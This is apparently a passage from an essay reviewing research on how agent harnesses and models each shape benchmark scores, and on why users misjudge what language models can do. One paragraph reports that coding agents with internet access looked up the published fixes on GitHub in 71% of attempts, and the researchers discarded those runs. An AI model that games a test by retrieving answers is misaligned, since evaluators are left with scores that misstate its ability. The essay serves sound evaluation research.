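The paper's headline figure is a ratio of 7.8. The numerator, 18.48, is the variance across harnesses for each model, averaged over the models. The denominator, 2.37, is the variance across models within each harness, averaged over the harnesses. Wang and colleagues prove that both averages include the interaction between model and harness. The interaction is 1.81 here, so 18.48 is 16.67 + 1.81, and 2.37 is 0.56 + 1.81. The ratio therefore shows whether the model or the harness matters more on average, but it doesn't separate the effect of either one from their interaction.

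The harness effect in this experiment is far too large to be chance. The two runs of each combination never differed by more than a point, which is unusually steady for this kind of test. The changes in ranking are less certain. Zhang and colleagues compared each pair of models across each pair of harnesses and found that the order reversed in six of nine cases. Three of those six reversals depend on a gap of half a point, which is one attempt in 200.

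The 88% is also partly a result of the study's design. The three models were chosen to be similar, so the model's share would be small whichever harnesses were used. The harnesses were chosen to be different, and one lacked features that most coding products have. Replacing Kimi K2.6 with a much weaker model would raise the model's share even with the same harnesses. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the 7.8 is not universal and that the result depends on which harnesses are sampled.

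### What happens when nothing changes

Liu and Han (October 2026) asked whether switching harnesses changes a score more than rerunning the same harness does. A rerun with the same model, harness and tasks can still produce a different score because sampling is random.

Researchers ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, three harnesses that people use in practice. All seven attempted the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, and four also attempted a larger set with 445 scorable problems.

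An overall score can stay the same even when outcomes on individual problems change. Suppose two runs each solve 20 of the 45 hard problems, but the second fails three that the first solved and solves three that the first failed. Then 6 of the 45 outcomes, or 13%, have changed. On the hard set, the median change was 13% both for reruns and for switching harnesses. Switching models changed 26% of outcomes.

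The agents' behaviour followed the same pattern. Liu and Han compared which files two attempts at the same problem edited, with 1 meaning identical sets. The average was 0.80 when the same model and harness ran again, 0.79 when the harness changed and 0.74 when the model changed. So a model mostly edited the same files whichever harness it used.

No harness was consistently best. On the hard set, each of the three harnesses had the best score with two of the seven models, and two harnesses tied on the remaining model. The larger set gave twelve comparisons, three pairs of harnesses for each of four models. In eight of them, the 90% interval for the difference in scores lay entirely within 5 points of zero. The other four all involved OpenCode with one of two Qwen models. Averaged over the four models, the scores for Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, although the two harnesses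 differ greatly in size.

A single run is not enough to establish a harness effect. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, no two harnesses differed by more than 0.2 points the first time. When Liu and Han repeated the test, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

Small test sets make this worse. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 problems would detect a real difference of 13 points only about half the time, and that one with 445 problems would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five. Many published claims about harnesses concern smaller differences than these.

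### The exceptions, and the bill

Some harness effects were real. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses, probably because it doesn't continue replies cut off at the length limit. Raising the limit on the affected problems increased the number of successful attempts from 86 to 99 out of 146. This supports the explanation, but the increase could still be chance.

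With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard set, OpenCode was again ahead. It solved 27 of the 45 problems in each run, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20, a lead of 14 percentage points. With the same model on the larger set, its lead was less than 2 points. So a team that tests a harness with one model, or on one set of problems, can't assume the result holds for another model or set.

Harnesses differed more clearly in cost. On the hard set, GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per attempt in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable improvement in results. The cost per solved problem was 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. For Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

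A harness with shorter instructions can use more tokens overall. Mini-SWE-agent sends the shortest instructions, but it used the most tokens because DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in it, compared with 104 in Claude Code.

### The same split with unequal models

Liu and Han's results on the larger set can be split the same way as the earlier experiment's. This table shows the percentage solved, averaged where they ran a combination twice.

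| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.7 | 70.9 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.2 | 79.3 | 70.1 | 75.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83.4 | 81.8 | 83.6 | 82.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 93.1 | 93.4 | 93.9 |
| Average | 81.6 | 81.3 | 78.4 | 80.4 |

Average scores differ by up to about 25 points between models and up to about 3 between harnesses. The model accounts for 94% of the variance, the harness for 2% and the interaction between them for 4%, though all three figures include some chance variation between runs.

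The Claude Opus 5.5 row covers only the 391 problems that all three harnesses completed. This restriction probably makes little difference, since the model solved 94.4% of the full set in Claude Code and 95.1% of the smaller one. Leaving the row out makes more difference because it removes the strongest model, and the shares become 82%, 8% and 10%.

These numbers don't refute Zhang and colleagues, who limit their claim to comparable models. The models here range from a 35-billion-parameter open model to Claude Opus 5.5, which is too wide a range for that claim to cover. Refuting it would require testing models of similar ability on long tasks and still finding that the model mattered more than the harness.

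The hard set allows a rough version of that test. Four of the seven models (two from DeepSeek, GLM-5.3-Flash and HY4-Preview) had similar scores, averaging between 43% and 53% across the harnesses. When the scores of these four models are averaged for each harness instead, the results range from 48% to 50%. Even among similar models, then, the harness made less difference on average than the model did, though with 45 problems much of the spread between models could be chance.

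Liu and Han's results show an imbalance in the claim, which limits the comparison to similar models but allows any harness. The harness share shrinks among three well-developed coding harnesses for the same reason that the model share shrinks among three similar models. Someone choosing between two mature products should expect a smaller difference than the 88% suggests, while someone whose harness lacks basic features might gain a lot by changing it.

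### Medical tasks

Wang and colleagues tested a wider range of work, running five open models in five harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, on 107 medical tasks. The tasks involved clinical calculations, finding facts in long patient histories, processing clinical data, and using hospital websites in a browser. They ran each combination of model, harness and task three times, for a total of 8,025 runs, so they could measure chance variation separately.

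On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for another 12%, and reruns for 18%. The harness mattered most for finding facts in patient histories, where it accounted for 25% of the variance, or 40% with the interaction included. Those histories are longer than a context window, so the agent has to search the files and load the right passage. Even there, across all five models, changing the model moved scores more than changing the harness. Among the three models the paper features most prominently, changing the harness moved scores more, so the answer again depends heavily on which models are compared.

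No harness was best throughout. The leading harness was clearly ahead of the runner-up in only two of the 20 combinations of model and task type. In both, the leader was Claude Code and the model was GPT-OSS-120B.

The researchers found that scores on calculations and patient histories differed between harnesses mainly because some harnesses produced an answer less often. The share of attempts with an answer varied by as much as 54 percentage points between harnesses using the same model. On the questions that every harness had answered, scores usually varied by only 2 to 6 points. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, one harness hit the one-hour limit on 50 of 96 calculation attempts, so a reader who saw only its low score might conclude that the model was bad at arithmetic.

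### Do model rankings survive a change of harness?

People mostly use leaderboards to compare models, and a harness distorts that comparison only if it helps some models more than others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of this distortion using almost 30,000 attempts from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many models in more than one harness.

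Reliability, scored from 0 to 1, is the share of the variance in measured performance that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. For rankings of complete systems, each a particular model in a particular harness, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99. For rankings of the models alone, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. A leaderboard that is a good guide for choosing a finished agent can therefore be a poor guide for choosing a model to build on.

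Adding more tasks does not fix this. If a benchmark had unlimited tasks, the reliability of its model ranking would be

M / (M + I/n)

where M is the variance from lasting differences between models, I is the variance from the interaction and n is the number of harnesses tested. Suppose M and I are equal. One harness then gives a reliability of 0.5, however many tasks the models attempt. Two harnesses give 0.67 and four give 0.8. In the real data, unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10. For Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites, it would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153.

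Hardy and colleagues also estimated how similar a model ranking would be if someone repeated it in a different harness. On the same scale, they estimated 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research, and 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web. The Online-Mind2Web estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from near zero to 0.58, because most of the benchmarks had only two or three harnesses.

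Part of Hardy and colleagues' analysis seems to conflict with Liu and Han's. Hardy and colleagues found it likely that harnesses differ more than models do in which tasks they help with. Liu and Han looked for problems that one harness reliably solved and another didn't, and found no sign of them. The choice of harnesses may explain this. Liu and Han's three harnesses were all designed for coding, while the Holistic Agent Leaderboard often compares a general-purpose harness with one built for the benchmark. That difference can change scores substantially. According to Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a small set of software problems in SWE-agent, a harness designed for such work, and 34% in the leaderboard's general harness.

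### Better models in the same harness

Putting a better model in the same harness often changes an agent's score a lot, which would be unlikely if the harness explained most of the score. This happened in ARC-AGI-3's official harness. Guo and colleagues report that newer models raised Terminal-Bench scores across whole families of harnesses. In BrowserGym, a harness for web tasks, WebArena benchmark scores ranged from 13.6% with GPT-4o-mini to 51.2% with Gemini 3 Pro.

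On the same benchmark, the choice of harness can matter about as much as the choice of model. GPT-4o scored 19.2% in one WebArena harness and 54.6% in another, a gap of 35 points. The gap between the best and worst models in BrowserGym was 38 points. The harness results come from separate teams, and some harnesses searched through several actions before choosing one, so the better scores may have used more computation.

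The benefit of an upgrade can also depend on the harness. When DeepSeek replaced V4-Flash with V4.1-Flash, the number of hard problems solved in Liu and Han's tests changed as follows:

| Harness | V4-Flash | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 21, 23 | 24, 23 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 22 | 21, 20 |
| OpenCode | 19 | 27, 27 |

Each number is the score from one run, out of 45 problems. A user would have seen a large improvement in OpenCode but might have noticed little or none in mini-SWE-agent. Part of the gain in OpenCode may be luck, since the older model ran in it only once. In Claude Code, moving from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 added an average of one solved problem out of 45, which is too small a gain to distinguish from chance.

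### Does a harness matter most when it withholds something?

A harness may have a large effect when it withholds something the model needs, such as memory, time or a tool it can use, and a small effect once it provides those things. This could explain much of the evidence. Astra gained a great deal when the harness stopped discarding its private reasoning. Liu and Han's three products withheld little and scored nearly the same.

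Wang and colleagues tested this most directly. They built a harness that let them switch off one feature at a time, and limited the input to about 65,000 tokens. Without summaries of old steps, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's success rate on browser tasks fell from 44% to 5%, because the history exceeded the limit in 67 of 72 attempts. On the calculation tasks, which are much shorter, removing the summaries made no noticeable difference.

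Models also differ in which harness features they need. Without a feature that displays its current plan at every step, GPT-OSS-120B gave up on browser tasks after a median of 63 turns instead of 176.5, and its success rate fell from 18% to about zero. Qwen's success rate on the same tasks didn't change.

Other results fit the idea less well. Without compaction, mini-SWE-agent overflowed Qwen3.8-27B's context window on 11 of the 45 hard problems, but the other harnesses failed most of those problems too, so the overflows probably lowered its score less than their number suggests. It is also unclear what DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash could have lacked in mini-SWE-agent that would explain why it scored 14 points higher with OpenCode.

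A harness can also lower a model's score by giving it too much history or too many tools. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the minimal harness allowed a history of about 200,000 tokens and offered every tool. The improved one allowed 32,000 tokens and offered fewer tools, yet all three models scored 3.5 to 7 points higher with it. It also handled errors better, so the shorter history may not explain the whole gain. But in the minimal harness, models often found a plausible repair and then lost track of important details or ran out of steps.

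The idea is also too easy to apply after the fact, because any feature that raises a score can be described as something the model was missing. Researchers only really test the idea when they name the feature first and then remove it, as Wang and colleagues did.

The idea leaves out that a harness can also have a large effect by supplying the answer. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents had internet access. Agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the published repair on GitHub in 71% of attempts, and nearly all of those attempts passed. Liu and Han discarded the results and reran everything offline.

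A harness can also make the decisions that a test is supposed to measure. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark in which an agent must collect trade records from an unreliable service by fetching every page, retrying after errors, removing duplicates and submitting the result. The standard harness did all of this automatically. Models from Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scoring was also flawed because it checked the form of the submission but not whether the records were correct.

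When the researchers let the models make those decisions and compared the submissions with the true records, eight models that had been indistinguishable scored from 0 to 0.974 out of 1. Revealing these differences required correcting both the harness and the scoring. The fifth claim in "glorified autocomplete" was true of the original benchmark, because the software around the model made those decisions.

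## Why might users see less than a model can do, or believe they see more?

Most people judge language models by the answers they get themselves. Those answers depend on the model, but also on how they asked, which version they used and what software came with it. Someone who types a vague question into a free chat window may conclude that the model can do very little. It is just as easy to overestimate a model, because a fluent answer can be wrong and a person who feels faster with an AI tool can be slower.

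### One request in several messages

People often start a conversation with half a request and add the details as they go. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measures how this affects models' answers, using 600 complete instructions from existing tests, each split into pieces. One of the instructions is a school arithmetic problem that asks how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

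In the split version, the first message contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for his snowball fight. The rate, the target and the melting each come in a separate message. If a model answers as soon as it has the rate and the target, its answer will be three hours. When the message about melting arrives, the model has to abandon an answer that is already in its context.

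Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. Fifteen models attempted every instruction ten times in each format. These are the average scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the test:

| Task | Whole request at once | The pieces as one list | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 97.4% | 95.7% | 68.1% |
| Querying a database | 97.3% | 94.9% | 43.8% |
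| Calling other software | 97.8% | 98.1% | 36.3% |
| Arithmetic | 90.2% | 89.3% | 64.3% |

Across all the models and six tasks, splitting the request over several messages cut the score by an average of 39%. Rewording the request did little harm, as the middle column shows, so the loss came from the splitting.

Laban and colleagues also used the ten attempts to compare good conversations with bad ones. In the best tenth of conversations, scores were only 16% lower than when the model received the whole request at once. But the gap between good and bad conversations for the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models could still do most of the tasks, but much less reliably.

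Laban and colleagues attribute this to models answering too early, filling in missing details with assumptions and then relying on their own wrong attempts. The two reasoning models tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. They wrote longer replies, which left more room for assumptions. Reducing the randomness of the sampling helped only a little. In a smaller test with two models, the problem appeared even when a request was split into only two messages.

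Repeating all the details at the end of a conversation helps, but less than starting a new conversation with them. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59.1% when the request was split across messages. Its score rose to 76.6% when the simulated user added a final message listing all the details again, and to 90.9% when the same list opened a new conversation. The model had all the information in the last two cases, so the earlier exchange itself seems to have lowered the score.

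Few real users reveal a request in the smallest possible pieces, which made the simulation harder than most real conversations. But it was also easier in some ways, because the simulated user always supplied every detail in the end and never changed its mind, and the model had several chances to answer, since the conversation stopped as soon as it gave a right answer. Laban and colleagues think the losses in real conversations are probably larger.

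### Newer models in the same test

All fifteen models are now old. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes a retest by Laban's team, in which the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%. Results improved most in Python programming, where some models lost only 10% to 20%.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a version of the test on two recent commercial models and three others. It reports losses in points out of 100, so they are not comparable with the percentages above.

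| Model | Points lost when the request is split |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

When requests were explained gradually, the newest models' scores dropped less than GPT-4o's, but they still dropped a lot. Grok 4.5 scored highest on whole requests but did not have the smallest drop, so a high score on an ordinary test is a poor guide to how well a model performs when a request is explained gradually.

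Li and colleagues also tested how much the models' own earlier replies hurt their performance. They replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model answer the last message again. Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average. They rose by 22.3 points for calling other software but fell by 13.3 for writing code, perhaps because the earlier replies contained code that the model could build on.

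Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the failure lies in communication between user and model, not in a lack of capability. *Found in Conversation* (2026) supports this view with evidence that training a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to wait until it had enough information raised its score on requests split across turns from 44.7% to 71.7%. The only answers it learned from were its own answers to complete requests, so the training mostly taught it when to answer, though that is also a skill it had lacked.

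Scores also fall in conversations where each message asks something new. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real questions from patients, GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 59.0 on the second follow-up. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% to 68.6% over the same number of turns. These drops are harder to interpret because later questions may be more difficult. In *ToolTurns*, the model that judged the answers also wasn't given the results of earlier tool use, which may have made some good answers look unsupported.

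### What the request leaves out

Sometimes the missing details never arrive. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, give the example of a person who asks a travel chatbot:

> Plan a 7-day China trip for me in July

The chatbot replied with a cheerful route from Beijing to Xi'an and Shanghai. Here is the same request with some context supplied (the details are invented):

> Plan a 7-day trip to China in July for two adults and a six-year-old. We've already seen Beijing. Our daughter gets ill in the heat, so we'd like somewhere cool with short journeys. We have British passports. Tell us what entry documents we need, and ask me about anything else that would change the plan.

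The first route would be a poor answer to the second request because it starts in a city the family has seen and ignores the heat, but no model could have known either fact from the first request. The second request only adds details that a human travel agent would have found out by asking, without clever wording or special technique. The chatbot could have asked too, so it is partly to blame.

Yang and colleagues tested how often models meet requirements that people leave out of their prompts. They drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: giving travel advice, explaining code and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated some of the requirements, and the researchers checked the answers against all of them. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 reliably met 41.1% of the unstated requirements, meaning that more than 98% of answers satisfied each one. Stating a requirement raised the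 rate at which models met it by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

The models guessed 70.7% of the unstated formatting requirements, such as beginning with a summary, but only 22.9% of those that apply only in certain situations, such as warning a traveller about the weather. So a short prompt may get a well-organised answer that misses what mattered in that person's case.

Models also meet requirements less consistently when the prompt doesn't state them. After one update, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to write answers that were easy to skim, unless the prompt asked for that. Users who had never asked might have thought the model had got worse in general.

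Models follow each instruction less reliably when a prompt contains many of them. In one test, models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, the rate fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) later tested three other models and found a steeper fall. Each followed a single instruction about 96% of the time, but when given twenty at once, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. Users get better results by supplying the facts that change the answer than by giving a long list of rules about how to write it.

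### The same chess game in another format

Even a complete request can fail to reveal a skill if it is in the wrong format. In *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*, the blogger Dynomight had 13 language models play against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at its lowest difficulty. All of them played terribly except gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model that continues a text instead of replying in a chat.

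The older model's input is the record of a game, which Wallis describes as looking like "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3." The next move is the obvious continuation. A chat model receives the same record inside a message and has to write a reply, a format in which chess records rarely appear in ordinary text.

Dynomight first considered four explanations, including that instruction tuning destroys the ability to play chess and that the older model had trained on more games. The programmer Simon Willison summarises the second round of tests in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*. Those tests suggested that the format was mainly responsible. GPT-4o played almost as well as the older model when Dynomight gave it three examples and had it repeat all the moves so far before adding its own. Repeating the moves puts the game record into the model's own output, so the next move is again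 a continuation. Adding a list of the legal moves made play worse.

GPT-4o already had the skill, but an ordinary request did not bring it out. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the search for prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's skills. The result counts against the idea that instruction tuning had destroyed the skill. It doesn't rule out a difference in training data, and Dynomight claimed only a partial explanation. Finding the right format also took a lot of experimenting, which few people would attempt after seeing a chatbot play chess badly.

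### Models alone and models with patients

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial at Oxford by Bean, Payne and colleagues, found a large gap between how language models performed alone and how people performed with the same models. The trial gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Each person had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, and the control group used whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

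The researchers also gave the full written descriptions directly to the models. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

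The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people in the control group as for those with a language model. The groups were about equal at choosing what to do next, and most people in every group chose wrongly.

The relevant condition got lost at two points. First, participants didn't tell the model enough. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the first message gave only part of the information. In 7 of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later. When the model was tested on its own, it effectively received the whole request at once, while participants gave it in pieces and left some of them out.

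The second loss came when the model named the right condition but the participant didn't use it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions on participants' final lists, 38.7% were correct, so people were barely better than chance at picking the correct suggestions.

The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

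Bean and colleagues then repeated the trial with language models playing the patients. The simulated patients got better results than the real people, and their results only weakly predicted which cases would go wrong. This is a reason to be cautious about any experiment with simulated users, including the one with the split requests.

All three models date from 2024, and the participants were only acting out an illness. A newer model might ask better questions, and a frightened patient might describe symptoms either more or less carefully. The trial's results can easily mislead people in both directions. Someone who read only that the models found a relevant condition 95% of the time would expect far too much of a medical chatbot, while a participant who got nothing useful from one might underrate what it can do.

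### Which model did people try?

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who helped found OpenAI and later led AI at Tesla, argued that people disagree about AI partly because they have used different products. Many, he said, had tried the free version of ChatGPT sometime in the previous year and let it settle their opinion. Others had laughed at videos of OpenAI's voice mode failing to work out whether to drive or walk to a car wash. He thought voice mode was somewhat neglected, and contrasted it with the company's paid coding agent, Codex, which could work for an hour and coherently restructure a large program.

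His second point was that paying for the best model is not enough to notice the recent gains, which were largest in programming, mathematics and research, and much smaller in search, writing and advice. He attributed this difference to reinforcement learning, which works best where a program can check the result, as it can with code but not with an essay, and to companies putting more effort into technical work because it earns them more. Someone who pays for the best model and uses it for emails may report little change, while a programmer with the same subscription is amazed.

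Karpathy was describing what he saw on social media and offered no measurements. The retest of split requests supports part of his argument, since it found the biggest improvement in Python. But his account also explains how programmers could overestimate the models. They see them work in the models' strongest field, and a model's success at repairing a program doesn't show how well it would advise a patient.

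### Seven times the thinking

OpenAI calls the gap between what AI tools can do and what people do with them a "capability overhang". *Ending the Capability Overhang* (OpenAI, January 2026) compares ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who all pay for the same plan. A user at the 95th percentile used seven times as much of what OpenAI calls "thinking capabilities" as the median user, and almost three times as much per message. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as much as the typical subscriber.

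"Thinking capabilities" here means reasoning tokens, which make up a model's private reasoning. OpenAI counts them because models tend to write more for harder questions. The number of tokens measures effort, so it doesn't show whether anyone benefited. A request for a recipe needs few, and a muddled request might use many. On ARC-AGI-3, better memory settings raised a model's score while it wrote far fewer tokens.

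A gap of this kind doesn't prove that the median user is missing anything, either, because in most activities the keenest 5% do far more than the typical person. To show an overhang, OpenAI would need evidence that ordinary users have tasks the model could do well but don't use it for them. It offers some, reporting that 19% of monthly users of ChatGPT's business version had never tried data analysis and 14% had never used a reasoning model. In a survey of 9,000 workers, those who used more of the advanced features also reported saving more time. But the time savings are the workers' own estimates, and people with suitable work may be more likely both to use the features and to save time.

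OpenAI has an interest in the conclusion because it sells the product, and the same document promotes its programme for governments that want to increase their use of AI. It admits that reasoning tokens are an imperfect measure, but argues that the true gap is probably larger because the figures leave out its most advanced users.

The technology analyst Benedict Evans offers a different explanation in an essay that Willison (2026) quotes. He writes that if people use ChatGPT a couple of times a week at most and can't think of a use for it on an average day, it hasn't changed their lives. To him, talk of a capability gap seems "a way to avoid saying that you don't have clear product-market fit", that is, a product that meets a need many people have.

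The usage figures fit both Evans's explanation, that the median user has looked at what the model can do and found little use for it, and OpenAI's, that the median user hasn't looked. Giving ordinary users a better model and some training would help show which is right. Evans thinks OpenAI is already planning something close to the first step, giving them a better model. He puts the share of users who don't pay at 90% or more, and argues that advertising is partly a way to fund giving them the most powerful models, in the hope that they will use them more. His figure also suggests how many people Karpathy's first point could apply to.

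### Feeling faster

People can also believe they are getting more from a model than they are. In 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each of 246 tasks. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

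A developer does each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they can't compare the two. Writing less code by hand may feel like progress even when checking and correcting the model's code takes longer. The conditions were also unusually hard for the tools, because the developers already knew their projects so well that a model could add less.

METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, found signs that AI was now saving developers time. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect. METR had little confidence in these estimates because some developers refused to join a study that required them to do half their tasks without AI, and many who joined held back the tasks they least wanted to do without it. Since AI probably helps most with those tasks, the true time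 saving may well be larger.

The first result is therefore out of date as a measure of how AI affects programmers' speed. The gap between people's estimates and their measured speed is a separate finding, and the follow-up gives no reason to trust such estimates more than before. The same caution applies to the time savings that workers reported to OpenAI.

Users can also overestimate a model by checking only the changes they asked for. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) measured how well documents survived many rounds of editing by models. With documents of about 10,000 tokens, GPT 5.4's score had fallen to 59.9% by the end. The damage was worse with longer documents and with more rounds of editing, and it never levelled off in runs of up to 100 rounds. A person who asked for a new paragraph and found it in place would have no reason to reread the other twenty pages.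 The damage is also hard to spot because, like a hallucinated date, it doesn't look wrong.

### When is a bad answer evidence about the model?

The medical trial contains an example of each kind of failure. The models nearly always named a relevant condition when given the full description, so the participants' poor results on that question are mostly evidence about the setup. But even with the full description, the models chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time. More careful typing by the participants would not have fixed that, at least with those models and that way of asking.

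Users can make the same comparison outside a laboratory. After a bad answer, a user can put the whole request, with the missing facts, into a fresh conversation, or try a current model with the tools the task needs. If the answer is now good, the first failure was weak evidence about what the model can do. Each reasonable setup that still fails makes it more likely that the model itself is the cause. The damaged documents are fairly strong evidence of a limit in the models, because the four models tested with and without tools damaged them either way, and did worse with the tools. The failures on stacked instructions are also fairly strong evidence, because the prompts stated every instruction.

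Repeating the same prompt is a weaker check. Suppose a model succeeds at a task 60% of the time. It will fail a single attempt 40% of the time, so one failure means very little, but it would fail three in a row only about 6% of the time. If all three attempts used the same vague request, though, they may have failed for the same reason, and the user has learned only that the vague request doesn't work. The chess tests also show that a setup can fail repeatedly without anyone realising that the setup is the problem, so a run of failures doesn't prove that the model lacks the skill.

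Users can also overestimate a model from one good answer. The answer may have been right by luck, or the user may have supplied the difficult part in the question. When an expert gets excellent work from a model by rejecting its first three attempts, the result shows what the expert and the model can do together. A beginner using the same model might have accepted the first attempt.

How much the gap between what a model can do and what users get from it matters depends on the decision. Someone who wants to know whether a model could find a weakness in a computer system, or prove a theorem, should look at its best results, because a skilled user will look for the setup that produces them. A health service considering a chatbot for patients needs to know how well it works for them, including those who forget to mention a symptom. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such systems with real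 users before release, because the models' results on exam questions and with simulated patients did not predict how well people did.
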